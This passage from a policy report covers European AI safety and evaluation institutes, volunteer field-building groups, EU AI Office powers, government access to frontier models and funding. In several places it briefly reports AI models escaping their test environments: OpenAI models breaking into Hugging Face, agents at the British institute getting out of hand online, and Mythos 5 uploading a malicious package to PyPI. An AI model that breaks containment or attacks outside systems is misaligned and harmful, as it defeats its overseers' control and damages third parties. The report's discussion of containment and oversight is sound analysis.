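A newer group, iaS, concentrates on AI and on field-building. It is based in Madrid, with a branch in Valencia and a group in Barcelona, and runs seminars, a course on strategy for artificial general intelligence, and events for people who want to enter the field. BlueDot Impact, a British organisation known for its AI safety courses, sponsors it. On its website, *Seguridad de la IA en español*, the group argues that more than 650 million people speak Spanish while the debate on AI safety takes place in English. It therefore links up with groups in Mexico, Colombia and Buenos Aires, and its natural audience is Spanish speakers worldwide. That makes it useful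 for recruitment, perhaps including for the new institute, but its courses do not give Spanish ministers a second opinion on policy.

### Clingendael's comparison

The Dutch foreign ministry commissioned a comparison of other countries' choices from Clingendael, an institute of international relations in The Hague, to help it prepare a strategy for AI diplomacy. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, April 2026) compares Britain, Denmark, France and Singapore. It scores each country on research into safety and auditing, on responsibility and sovereignty, on attracting investment, and on seeking international agreement.

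Heijmans and colleagues see Britain as almost the reverse of Spain. They praise its institute and the free evaluation software it developed, but find little regulation of AI beyond existing law and note that a bill to create an AI authority has stalled. They suspect that Britain renamed the institute to avoid offending the United States. They think France balances the different aims well but spreads responsibility across too many existing bodies to have a central structure.

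Denmark is the only one of the four countries for which the sources describe no state body that tests advanced models. Its AI strategy of December 2024 is mainly about using AI in the public sector, where a government taskforce wants to save at least 50 million working hours a year by 2035. The strategy also funds open Danish-language models and freely accessible Danish texts for training them. The nearest thing to a safety body is CAISA, the national centre for AI in society, which opened in May 2025. It makes academic research accessible to the public, gives advice, and has published a report on the stories people tell about artificial general intelligence.

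The Danish government set aside about €18 million for all of this, mostly for 2024 to 2027. That is less than a quarter of what the British institute receives in one year. The money pays for advice and language technology, and may reduce the labour needed in public administration. Denmark has to rely on others to learn what frontier models can do.

Heijmans and colleagues think the Netherlands can learn most from Singapore, another small, rich country, which concentrates on a few industries and has become a leader in AI safety. Singapore has a safety institute, and a foundation there publishes free tools for testing AI systems, so a small country can take part in this work.

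Yet they do not recommend a Dutch institute. They advise the government to follow its own interests and not be swayed by the enormous sums others are spending. They say research should ideally focus on preventing risks from large language models and from models with both civilian and military uses, including questions of human control and whether a model's behaviour matches human norms. They leave open who should do this work, much of which is what an evaluation institute does. They also warn that most of the policies they compared are too new to evaluate. Their scores are based on documents and conversations with experts, so the scores show what governments are attempting but offer little evidence of what works.

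### Who does the work in the Netherlands

Under a bill that the Dutch government put out for consultation in April 2026, existing regulators would each supervise AI in their own field. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, would supervise AI in fields that have no obvious regulator, and would get a board member responsible for AI. It would coordinate the system with the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, RDI. The government wants companies to deal as far as possible with authorities they already know (Rijksoverheid, *Kabinet zet stap met toezicht op Europese AI-regels*, 2026). This is cheaper than building a separate agency like Spain's AESIA, but each regulator needs enough technical staff to examine AI products, which is also a problem for French regulators.

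Research bodies hold some of the technical knowledge. TNO, the organisation for applied research, built a Dutch-language model called GPT-NL with the national forensic institute, NFI, and SURF, which provides computing services to universities. Government agencies began trying it in 2026. Heijmans and colleagues welcome it as a way of understanding language models. Researchers learn a great deal by building a model, but they cannot learn from GPT-NL what the newest American or Chinese models can do.

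The Dutch security services cover another part of an institute's work. In December 2024 the civilian and military intelligence services and the national coordinator for counterterrorism published a joint analysis of AI threats. They judged that AI able to act by itself and gain control over people was not a threat to national security "for the time being", and expected the danger to come mainly from people deliberately misusing AI.

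In September 2026 Nicolaï, a senator for the Party for the Animals, asked ministers whether they still held this view after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into other companies' systems (Nicolaï 2026, *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)*). Nicolaï also asked which Dutch and European authorities could detect, investigate and, if necessary, immediately stop a threat that came from an AI system's own behaviour, with no hostile person behind it. This is a good question because regulators look at products, intelligence services look for adversaries, and a model that escapes from its developer's tests is not clearly either.

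### From a wish to an exploration

Prime Minister Rob Jetten backed a Dutch AI safety institute in mid-September 2026, in response to a proposal by Laurens Dassen, the leader of the pro-European party Volt. He would prefer to set it up with countries that already have one, such as France, Britain and Germany, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland*.

The cabinet's AI vision of 6 November was more cautious. According to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet kiest voor AI die Nederland vooruithelpt* (2026), the government "is exploring the possible founding" of a safety institute that could help it recognise and deal with new risks in time. The vision aims for enough Dutch knowledge and capacity to keep access to important technology, but explicitly not for full independence. IO+'s *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026) puts the cost of the whole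 plan at €120 million, which also has to cover infrastructure and support for small businesses. An institute with the British budget would use most of that in a little over a year.

Sharing an institute would cut costs, and Jetten's idea fits what Llorente recommends for Spain, but the Netherlands would have difficulty finding an institute to join. INESIA has no legal personality, so the Netherlands could not become a member as it could of a joint company or an international organisation. The British institute is part of a ministry. Germany has not yet settled the permanent form of its institute, so it may be the most practical partner, provided the Dutch decide what they want before the German government does.

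## Small national groups in Central and Northern Europe

The most common kind of national AI safety organisation is the small field-building group, run by volunteers or a few part-time staff. These groups hold courses and meetups and help members look for jobs in the field. Several grew out of effective altruism (EA), and some still share staff or a legal entity with their national EA association.

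### Hungary

Gergő Gáspár, who also founded EA Hungary, started AI Safety Hungary as a city group called Budapest AI Safety. It first ran an intensive course before the university term, then a weekly one, which drew 13 applicants, 7 of whom finished. In early 2024 the group opened its courses to the whole country and changed its name.

By the end of that year, five people at AI Safety Hungary worked a combined total of about 86 hours a week, equivalent to a little over two full-time posts, and four of them also ran EA Hungary. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, recommended a grant of $22,450 for seminars, career guidance and local fellowship programmes (*AI Safety Hungary*).

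The introductory course has a technical track and a policy track, both adapted from BlueDot Impact's syllabuses. Volunteers, usually former participants, lead the discussions, and people with little time can do the reading during the meetings. From 2023 the group advertised on social media, at first spending less than $250 per campaign. *Growing together*, a joint account by EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary of the period to the end of 2024, gives the results of four rounds.

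| Introductory course | Applied | Reached fourth session | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 38 | 18 | 16 |
| Spring 2024 | 72 | 30 | 17 |
| Summer 2024 | 132 | 36 | 22 |
| Autumn 2024 | 136 | 29 | 14 |

Applications more than tripled, but the number of people who finished was about the same at the end as at the beginning. The advertisements were still worth their low cost, because the discussion leaders judged 23 of the people recruited through the ads to be promising. In autumn 2024 members of the team used the method to start a separate marketing agency, Amplify, which had helped about 40 organisations by January 2025.

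The team reported that few people came to its monthly meetups, so it suspended them for most of 2024. It also regretted giving two lectures on AI safety, because hardly anyone in the audience then signed up for a course. EffiSciences had a similar experience with its talks in France.

The group says most of its impact came from helping a few very talented people into full-time AI safety work, but it doesn't say how many or what jobs they took. It also admits that it gave career advice inconsistently because its staff were short of time and contacted people late. This is a serious gap because career advice is the step that helps course graduates move into the field.

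### Poland and Prague

AI Safety Poland began in 2025, when Marcel Windys and Jakub Nowak, two members of the Polish EA community, opened a Slack workspace. It is legally a project of EA Poland, its fiscal sponsor. The organisers want to register a separate organisation, partly because the EA name confuses people who don't know the movement.

Two people who joined later gave the group much of its reach. Jakub Kryś, a SaferAI researcher in London, offered career advice to Poles who wanted to enter the field. Patryk Wielopolski, who now works for the research training programme MATS, knew many people in Polish universities and machine learning.

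Everyone in the group was an unpaid volunteer in spring 2026. Nowak had agreed to act as half-time director until the end of September and hoped to go full-time if there was funding. The group's only grant was $4,800 from BlueDot Impact, which approved it in under two hours. The money was mainly for the costs of five local events.

AI Safety Poland (2026) reported four meetups with speakers in the first quarter of the year. About 35 people came in Warsaw, where the room was full, 50 in Poznań, 85 in Kraków and 160 in Wrocław. Some talks covered subjects that an English-speaking group would be unlikely to choose. In Warsaw, a researcher from NASK, a state research institute, spoke on the safety of language models in languages other than English, and in Kraków, a speaker from the Bielik AI project presented safety mechanisms for Polish models.

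AI Safety Poland's Slack workspace grew from 85 to 120 monthly active users in the first quarter, and 545 people subscribed to the group's events calendar. These figures measure interest. The group calls career advice its most valuable work but does not report how many people have changed jobs after receiving it. The organisers doubt that a series of city meetups is the best use of their time, and would prefer one large event in Warsaw if they can pay for it. Their reading club had met twice by the end of March, and they have since advertised its eleventh session.

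In AI safety, Prague is best known for research. The Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) at Charles University, which Jan Kulveit helped to found, studies how AI systems and people behave when many of them interact. A university group can offer graduates of introductory courses research work in their own country, which a volunteer association can't.

### The Netherlands

Dutch students were running courses long before their government began to consider an institute. By November 2023, groups in Amsterdam, Delft, Groningen, Tilburg and Utrecht had 162 course completions in total, more than half of them in Delft and Groningen. *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* (HenningB and Herbert, 2023) described an attempt to bring these groups together with two campaigning organisations, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory.

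The forum agreed on the ambitious goals of trying out three activities for people who had finished the introductory course, working out how to approach established academics, and holding a national event for at least 200 people. By the second meeting it was clear that nobody had time for the working groups meant to do this, so the forum expected to only exchange information. HenningB and Herbert blamed the reliance on volunteers, and also named a shortage of senior mentors and of jobs for people who had taken the courses.

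Some of the same organisers then looked for a paid director. ENAIS's *AIS Netherlands is looking for a Founding Executive Director* proposed a full-time salary of €45,000 to €78,000 but noted that funding was not yet secured. The plan seems to have led to the Dutch Network for AI Safety, which launched at BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*, for which 37 people registered.

The country also has Safe AI Netherlands, which started in Groningen and has added chapters in Utrecht and Amsterdam. Its director, Alexander Müller, says more than 100 students have taken its course over at least nine rounds. Its research programme has four experienced supervisors, which partly fills the gap that the forum had identified. It has also worked with the municipality of Westerkwartier on rules for the use of AI. The two organisations cooperate, but both rely on volunteers, who were too few to sustain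 one forum in 2023.

### Germany, Switzerland and Sweden

Germany's first national programme was a shared online course, which AIS Collab Germany ran in winter 2023 and summer 2024. Across the two rounds, 123 people attended at least one session and 68 finished. In 2025 the course opened worldwide and received 372 applications. More of its participants came from London (32) than from Berlin (12).

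Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) took up the national role in January 2026 (SAIGE, 2026). Its founder and director, Jessica Pu Wang, is a mathematician at RWTH Aachen University. SAIGE runs a three-month online incubator for people in cities without a local group and plans a residential fellowship in Berlin. It says it wants to move "beyond volatile student initiatives" and build a stable organisation.

The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit that gave Wang a fellowship, writes in *Jessica Pu Wang* that before 2026 Germany had no dedicated home for AI safety talent and research. That claim is too sweeping, given the earlier course and the researchers at DFKI and CISPA who had already designed a national institute. But none of them was trying to recruit students across the country into the field full-time.

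SAIGE has also shown how a small group can connect with the new state institutes. It planned *2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day*, a conference for about 230 people with a closing panel on setting up such institutes in Europe.

In Switzerland, Zurich AI Safety has advertised for a director to professionalise its work, manage its volunteers and reach mid-career professionals as well as students. AI Safety Gothenburg, a smaller group in Sweden, offered one course on governance and one on alignment in spring 2024 (*AI Safety courses*). More than 20 groups around the world hosted the same courses, so a few local organisers could offer a complete programme without writing it themselves.

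### ENAIS

The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) aims to make that kind of sharing easier. Nine volunteers, among them Gáspár, launched it on 5 April 2023 because groups and researchers in different European countries had little contact with one another. ENAIS planned to create a member directory and help independent researchers who needed funding or a formal employer. It also hoped to connect researchers with policymakers working on the AI Act.

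ENAIS now gives most of its practical help through AI Safety Collab, the shared course to which the German programme belonged. A local group advertises the course and finds discussion leaders, while ENAIS trains them and handles applications and timetables. ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* estimated that a local organiser would need two to ten hours a week before the course and at most three once it began, which someone with a full-time job can manage.

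ENAIS has also helped start groups, including AI Safety Dublin and the Dutch network, and tried to start one in Brussels. ENAIS's *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels* acknowledged that a clumsy group could do more harm there than elsewhere because so much AI policy is made in the city.

The network itself is fragile. In October 2025 ENAIS was looking for a new director because Gáspár was leaving to run EA UK. It offered a six-month contract for 20 to 25 hours a week at €25 to €40 an hour, or €13,000 to €26,000 in total. In December it told a prospective discussion leader that it could not afford to pay people to lead groups. As of April 2026, ENAIS had published no posts on the Effective Altruism Forum since its course notice that December, so it had not announced a new director there.

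### The pipeline and its leaks

AI Safety Poland says it finds talented people, convinces them that the risks from AI are large and neglected, and helps them acquire skills and move into AI safety work. It thinks any group in a European country that is not a major AI power would describe its reasoning in much the same way. The Polish group relies mostly on international programmes and fellowships for training and placement, because it can't run its own.

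*Scaling AI Safety in Europe*, a 2025 essay by an organiser who planned to work from Zurich, argues that the first steps should be local because people stay interested in a subject when they can regularly meet others who share it, which is easiest in their own city and language. A national organisation can then do what a city group can't, such as dealing with ministries and universities or running courses for people in smaller towns. The essay gives AI Safety Bulgaria as an example of starting at the national level. A few volunteers began with online courses in 2024 and only later built up a group in Sofia.

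The evidence for the first step is reasonably good, and volunteers can evidently find interested people at low cost. In groups that have published figures, about half the people who start a course finish it: 47% in Hungary's autumn 2024 round, 55% over the two German rounds and, according to ENAIS, 54% in its recent rounds.

Much less is known about what happens to those people afterwards. AIS Collab Germany reported that around a quarter of participants were interested in a career in AI safety, but only 18 of the 63 active participants answered its survey in the first round and 8 of 60 in the second. A quarter of respondents is therefore four or five people in the first round and two in the second. The keenest participants were also probably more likely to reply. The organisers called their results indicative and recommended a follow-up survey after three months, which would at least show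 whether the interest had lasted.

A graduate's later job does not prove that the course led to it. Hungary's organisers tried to allow for this by estimating how many people would have gone to international EA conferences without them. They estimated that 16 of the 18 people who went to the Berlin conference in September 2024 would not have gone otherwise, but only about 3 of the 12 who went to London that May. The difference suggests that they were not simply taking credit for every attendee. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for jobs, which matter more.

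Funders and home countries may judge emigration differently. A funder who wants to reduce AI risk worldwide has little reason to mind if a Hungarian engineer moves to London, where most of Europe's AI safety jobs are. Hungarian taxpayers might mind, as might a ministry in Budapest that later wants its own expert. Emigrants can still contribute at home, as Kryś did by advising Poles from London and travelling to Wrocław to speak. The new institutes in Germany and Spain could also give graduates a reason to stay, if they hire people at the start of their careers.

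Volunteer turnover does more immediate damage. An intern helped AI Safety Hungary with its social media in spring 2024, and the accounts went fairly quiet after the intern left. Its staff also supported two students in Budapest who started an EA university group, ran one course for eight people and then let the group go dormant. Shared courses reduce this risk because a new volunteer can take over a group without rebuilding its teaching.

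The remaining weakness is that much of the network depends on a few people. Gáspár founded the Hungarian group and directed ENAIS, then joined the ENAIS board on leaving for EA UK. Lili Csabai ran operations for both Hungarian organisations while working on AI Safety Collab. Jonathan Claybrough sat on the boards of ENAIS and EffiSciences, and CeSIA listed him on its board too. These overlaps help ideas spread quickly between countries, which was the purpose of ENAIS. They also mean that one resignation can weaken groups in several countries, and that the people best placed to judge whether the model works often built it.

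## Ties to the EU AI Office, the international network and the AI companies

The institutes in Paris and Berlin study models owned by mostly American companies and cannot force a company to provide access. The EU AI Office can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. The International Network helps government testers agree on methods. But testing a model before its release still requires the developer's consent, and in 2026 European governments learned that they may also need the US government's consent.

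### The AI Office's powers

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate providers, order corrections and impose fines, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these risks as hacking, the manipulation of people, loss of control over a model, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Bitkom wants the German institute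 to study all of these except damage to fundamental rights. The Office checks whether a provider complies with the Act, while the institute is meant to tell the German government what a model means for Germany.

An investigation normally starts with a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. The Office must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn the company about fines. A company that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. If the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can ultimately order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

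Article 92 also lets the Office investigate systemic risks without first finding a company's documentation insufficient. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, an alert from the Office's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can be enough to start an investigation. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

The value of an evaluation depends on how much access the tester has to the model. A tester with only API access, the kind ordinary software uses, can send prompts and read answers, often with the company's safeguards still in place. A tester who has the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it independently and try removing those safeguards. The Commission's draft rules for evaluations allowed for both kinds of access. They also covered source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, according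 to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Each decision would have to specify which parts the company must open and on what conditions.

The Office first used its powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent two sets of information requests. One set concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. Mondaq expected model evaluations to follow.

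The Office has few people for that work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people, roughly a third of the British institute's technical staff. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has joined as lead scientific adviser, and the Scientific Panel has met for the first time. The right to see source code is of little use without people who can examine it, so the Office has a practical reason to want strong national institutes.

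### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

National nonprofits helped draft the Code. CeSIA was already doing so when it introduced itself in English, and SaferAI's Siméon Campos wrote about it in 2025. The work suited them because they could contribute their knowledge of risk management without access to anyone's models. Their influence is hard to measure, since a text drafted by many people seldom shows who proposed which clause.

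Both centres have since turned to enforcement. SaferAI was one of the organisations behind a letter that urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". CeSIA explained what is probably the same letter in its July newsletter. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Touzet wants the Office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

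OpenAI's models had just caused such an incident by breaking into Hugging Face. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that Europe had responded with "silence". The Commission also had political reasons for caution. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. The first large fine under the AI Act would probably provoke a similar response.

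### What a national body can ask of the Office

A market surveillance authority can ask the Commission to act against a model provider, as Pralle and colleagues point out in the case of the Bundesnetzagentur. An evaluation institute with no supervisory role lacks this right. It can send the Office a worrying test result, but the Office may decide not to act on it. A Commission official told Soares that the Office would monitor concerns from national regulators and citizens.

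The legal form of an institute therefore affects its ties to Brussels. In its first phase, the German institute consists of the Bundesnetzagentur and the BSI, so its testers work alongside officials who can make a formal request to Brussels. If the government turns it into a separate company, developers may trust it more, but its staff will have to persuade the Bundesnetzagentur to make such requests. INESIA would have to go through one of the French regulators it serves. The planned Spanish institute would still have a direct route, because its parent, AESIA, enforces the Act.

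Institutes may do better to go through the Scientific Panel, whose alert could lead to an evaluation if their findings convinced it. Institute staff might also work on evaluations as experts appointed by the Commission, if they met the Act's criteria. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a legal right to complain about the provider, and there are also channels for whistleblowers.

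An institute cannot order the Office to test a model, and it does not gain access to a model when the Office does. Article 92 covers compliance and systemic risks "at Union level". The Office has no duty to answer a narrower question, such as a German minister asking whether a new model could break into German banks.

It has also become clearer which cases go to Brussels and which to the member states. The Office supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model and those inside the largest online platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. National authorities supervise the rest. A fault in a developer's own chatbot would therefore usually be a case for the Office. This weakens the objection that a developer working with the Spanish institute would be showing its models to its own regulator, but AESIA's staff could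 still pass on what they found.

### The International Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the Seoul Statement. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and they first met in San Francisco in November 2024, according to Digital Watch. France was already a member when its institute, INESIA, opened two months later.

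The EU and France both belong to the international network because they do different jobs. The AI Office's safety unit does the usual work of a safety institute and represents the Office in meetings with its counterparts abroad. It does not cover France's national security, and France has its own laboratories and tests. The national security argument also applies to Germany and Italy, and both signed the Seoul Statement, but neither became a member. Germany apparently intends its new institute to join.

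The network's members have worked together mainly on joint tests. They ran a pilot in November 2024, compared safeguards in ten languages for the Paris summit in February 2025, and tested AI agents that July. France supplied its cybersecurity benchmark, and the AI Office helped to run the cybersecurity tests on agents.

The exercises make results comparable between countries, which would save the German institute much trial and error. They do not provide access to unreleased models.

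The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It dropped "safety" from its name as the American government turned against the word. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". A month later the US standards institute, NIST, told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of members. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* recounts these events but argues that the American retreat is smaller than it looks from Europe. The United States stayed in the Network, and the Trump administration's AI plan directs CAISI, the American testing centre, to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks.

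The commentary advises Europeans to propose joint work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or children's safety without calling it AI safety. This is practical advice, and the network's new name likewise leaves out the word "safety". The drawback is that governments can agree on how to measure a dangerous capability without agreeing on what a developer should do about it. Membership also did not protect Britain in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain's testers, even though both countries belong to the network.

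Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, still regards the Network as one of the most tangible results of the AI summits. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she proposes strengthening the Network and linking it to the UN's new Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from many regions. That would give countries without an institute more say in what the testers measure, but it would not give anyone more access to the models.

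### Who has tested a frontier model

Testing a model before release is more useful than testing it afterwards, because the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or delay the launch. After release, a test can mostly help people defend themselves. By early December 2026, the European state bodies were at very different stages.

| Body | Frontier models tested | Basis | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
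| British AI Security Institute | More than 30 advanced models, among them the Mythos series and GPT-5.5 | Voluntary cooperation by developers | Often before release, with an interruption in September 2026 |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5 and models from Mistral | Access from OpenAI and Anthropic; terms with Mistral not public | GPT-6 Astra about a week after release; Mythos 5 three months after its release to selected partners |
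| EU AI Office | AI agents in the Network's 2025 exercise | Joint testing; legal power to demand access since August 2026 | No public evaluation under the Act |
| INESIA, France | None publicly reported | French prompts served in a British test of Mistral Large | After release |
| BSI, for the German institute | None publicly reported | Talks with Anthropic about Mythos | Not applicable |
| Spanish government | Mythos Preview, to find flaws in software | Membership of Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Before general release |
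| Dutch government | None publicly reported | No institute yet | Not applicable |

The British institute is the only one of these bodies with a record of regularly testing models before release. The Decoder attributes the institute's international reputation to its extensive work on the Mythos series and GPT-5.5. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the American centre, early access to their models, and Microsoft has signed a similar agreement with the British institute. CAISI evaluates models before deployment, and developers frequently give it versions with reduced safety guardrails, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Microsoft will also develop shared datasets and testing procedures with CAISI's scientists. No continental institute has announced an agreement of this kind.

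The German government said in October that the BSI had only talked to Anthropic about Mythos. According to mobiFlip, however, the BSI has examined the July incident in which an OpenAI test model attacked Hugging Face.

### How ENISA got Claude Mythos

Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and shared it through Project Glasswing, whose first members were almost all American. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for such tools and asked for ENISA to have access. Parliament's internal market committee also invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

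Senior Commission officials then flew to San Francisco to ask in person. At the end of May, Anthropic offered to let ENISA join Glasswing, whose members may use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. The two sides took more than three months to settle the terms.

Anthropic wanted the American government's approval before it gave a foreign government access, and Washington had already cited national security to block several attempts to widen the programme. The EU worried that an agency using Mythos to look for weaknesses in European systems might reveal them to Anthropic. According to Clubic's *Claude Mythos arrive à l'ENISA, mais l'Europe veut garder ses données*, one point still open in June was how much access Anthropic would retain to the EU's systems. The White House then restricted foreign access to Mythos and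 to Fable, another powerful Anthropic model, and later eased the restrictions.

The Commission announced on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, but ENISA did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). OpenAI was much quicker than Anthropic. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with warnings about the model's hacking abilities, and ENISA had access about a week later.

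The Commission did not say whether its new legal powers had helped. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* presents the handover as one of the first practical uses of Article 55 of the AI Act, which is doubtful. Article 55 sets out providers' duties, while the power to evaluate models comes from Article 92 and belongs to the Commission, not to ENISA. Anthropic had also agreed in principle two months before the Office gained its enforcement powers. The deadline may have encouraged the company to finish the negotiations, but the timing alone does not prove that it did.

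In October ENISA was also testing how well Mistral's models could find, repair and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). As a French company, Mistral can cooperate without asking the US government, but ENISA cannot learn from its models what an attacker could do with a stronger American one.

### How Britain lost access and regained it

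Anthropic reportedly gave no explanation when the British institute did not get Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, counted a second refusal by Anthropic within a month.

The American government reversed its request in October. On 11 October, the Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relayed a Telegraph report that developers could again share new models with the institute before release. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the change the next day. He had reportedly lobbied for it, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for getting ministers and technology executives talking, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

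The episode complicates the German advice to copy the British institute. The institute's scientists earned their reputation with good tests, but a minister and a royal summit restored its access to the models. Germany and France can hire good scientists and lobby Washington, but Britain lost access for a time despite its long intelligence partnership with the United States.

### Dependence and the companies' reasons

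The known cases do not support Wählisch's warning that an institute may lose access because of harsh criticism. Britain lost access after a request from the White House, and nobody has shown that a developer punished an institute for a harsh report. But this effect would be hard to see from outside, since testers might soften a report before anyone read it.

Wählisch also notes that the arrangement benefits companies. A developer can mention in its own report on a model that a government institute tested the model, without disclosing what the testers found or what the company did about it, and readers may well take the mention as approval.

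The companies also have serious reasons for caution. A model that finds unknown flaws and writes working attacks becomes more dangerous with every organisation that holds it, especially when its safeguards are off. Testers can also cause accidents. In July, agents under test at the British institute, the most experienced in Europe, got out of hand on the live internet. A developer might reasonably hesitate to give the same model to a new team in Berlin or Madrid.

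Developers have had similar accidents, however. The day before ENISA's access became public, Anthropic published an evaluation showing that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The companies therefore cannot claim that models are always safer under their own control, which strengthens the case for outside testers who know how to contain the models.

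Some of the refusals were not really the companies' own decisions. An American developer that defied the White House to please a European agency would risk its business at home. The Decoder notes that the model providers are closely tied to their home governments, and the same holds for Chinese developers. A European institute that depends on a company's goodwill therefore also depends on politics in the company's home country.

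### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to make testing compulsory. Companies could not withdraw from tests required by law, so testers would not have to fear losing access if they criticised them. In September 2026 Germany and numerous other states backed an international initiative for binding safety tests and independent checks of especially capable models (Ben 2026, *KI unter Kontrolle*). But these governments cannot bind American developers unless the United States agrees, and Trump has repeatedly rejected binding safety requirements.

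Article 92 of the AI Act already gives the EU a compulsory test, and Virkkunen told Reuters in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. But the AI Office has to find enough skilled testers, and its strongest sanction, restricting a model's availability in the EU, matters less to a company that has not yet offered the model there. Mythos went to a few dozen chosen organisations in its first months, so the threat of losing the European market would have had little force.

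About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want an international body to set containment standards for AI with advanced hacking abilities. They propose that developers at first cut such models off from outside networks, under independent oversight, and that the body keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually be public. Their letter, described in Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), came a month after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures with no formal means of enforcement. The scientists consider voluntary commitments inadequate. An international body could also reassure developers, if meeting its containment standards let a team prove that it was fit to handle a dangerous model.

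European governments could also reduce their dependence by using more than one supplier. OpenAI's release of a specialised cybersecurity model in the spring gave the EU an alternative to Anthropic while it was negotiating, and the French bank BNP Paribas is working with Mistral on a European one. Having several suppliers improves a buyer's bargaining position but helps an evaluator less, because an evaluator needs to examine the particular model that causes concern.

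The institutes can do some things without waiting for a treaty. Wählisch wants the German institute to strictly control its agents' access to outside networks, monitor every test continuously and let an independent body review serious incidents, so that it faces the same scrutiny it applies to companies. Good containment would answer one of the developers' best objections. An institute could also agree on publicity terms before a test, for instance that the company may mention the test only if the institute may publish its main findings, including any criticism.

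## Where the money comes from

Ministries fund the state bodies, partly by lending them staff. The nonprofits rely on donations, and the larger donations come from a few donors, most of them outside the recipient's country.

Only the British institute has a clear published budget, and the state does not pay for all of its work. Its Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of donors that the donation platform Manifund updates regularly, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funds among the project's backers. An institute in Berlin or Madrid could copy this arrangement, but it would then be taking research money from companies whose models it is supposed to test.

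### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The most detailed public record of grants to European groups comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an American organisation that collects and evaluates applications for wealthy donors. Most of the money is from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined Tallinn as a donor in 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains how the fund divides its money. Twelve evaluators, called recommenders, estimate for each applicant how much good an extra dollar would do at different levels of funding. Jaan Tallinn makes similar estimates of how much to rely on each recommender. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn can adjust the result.

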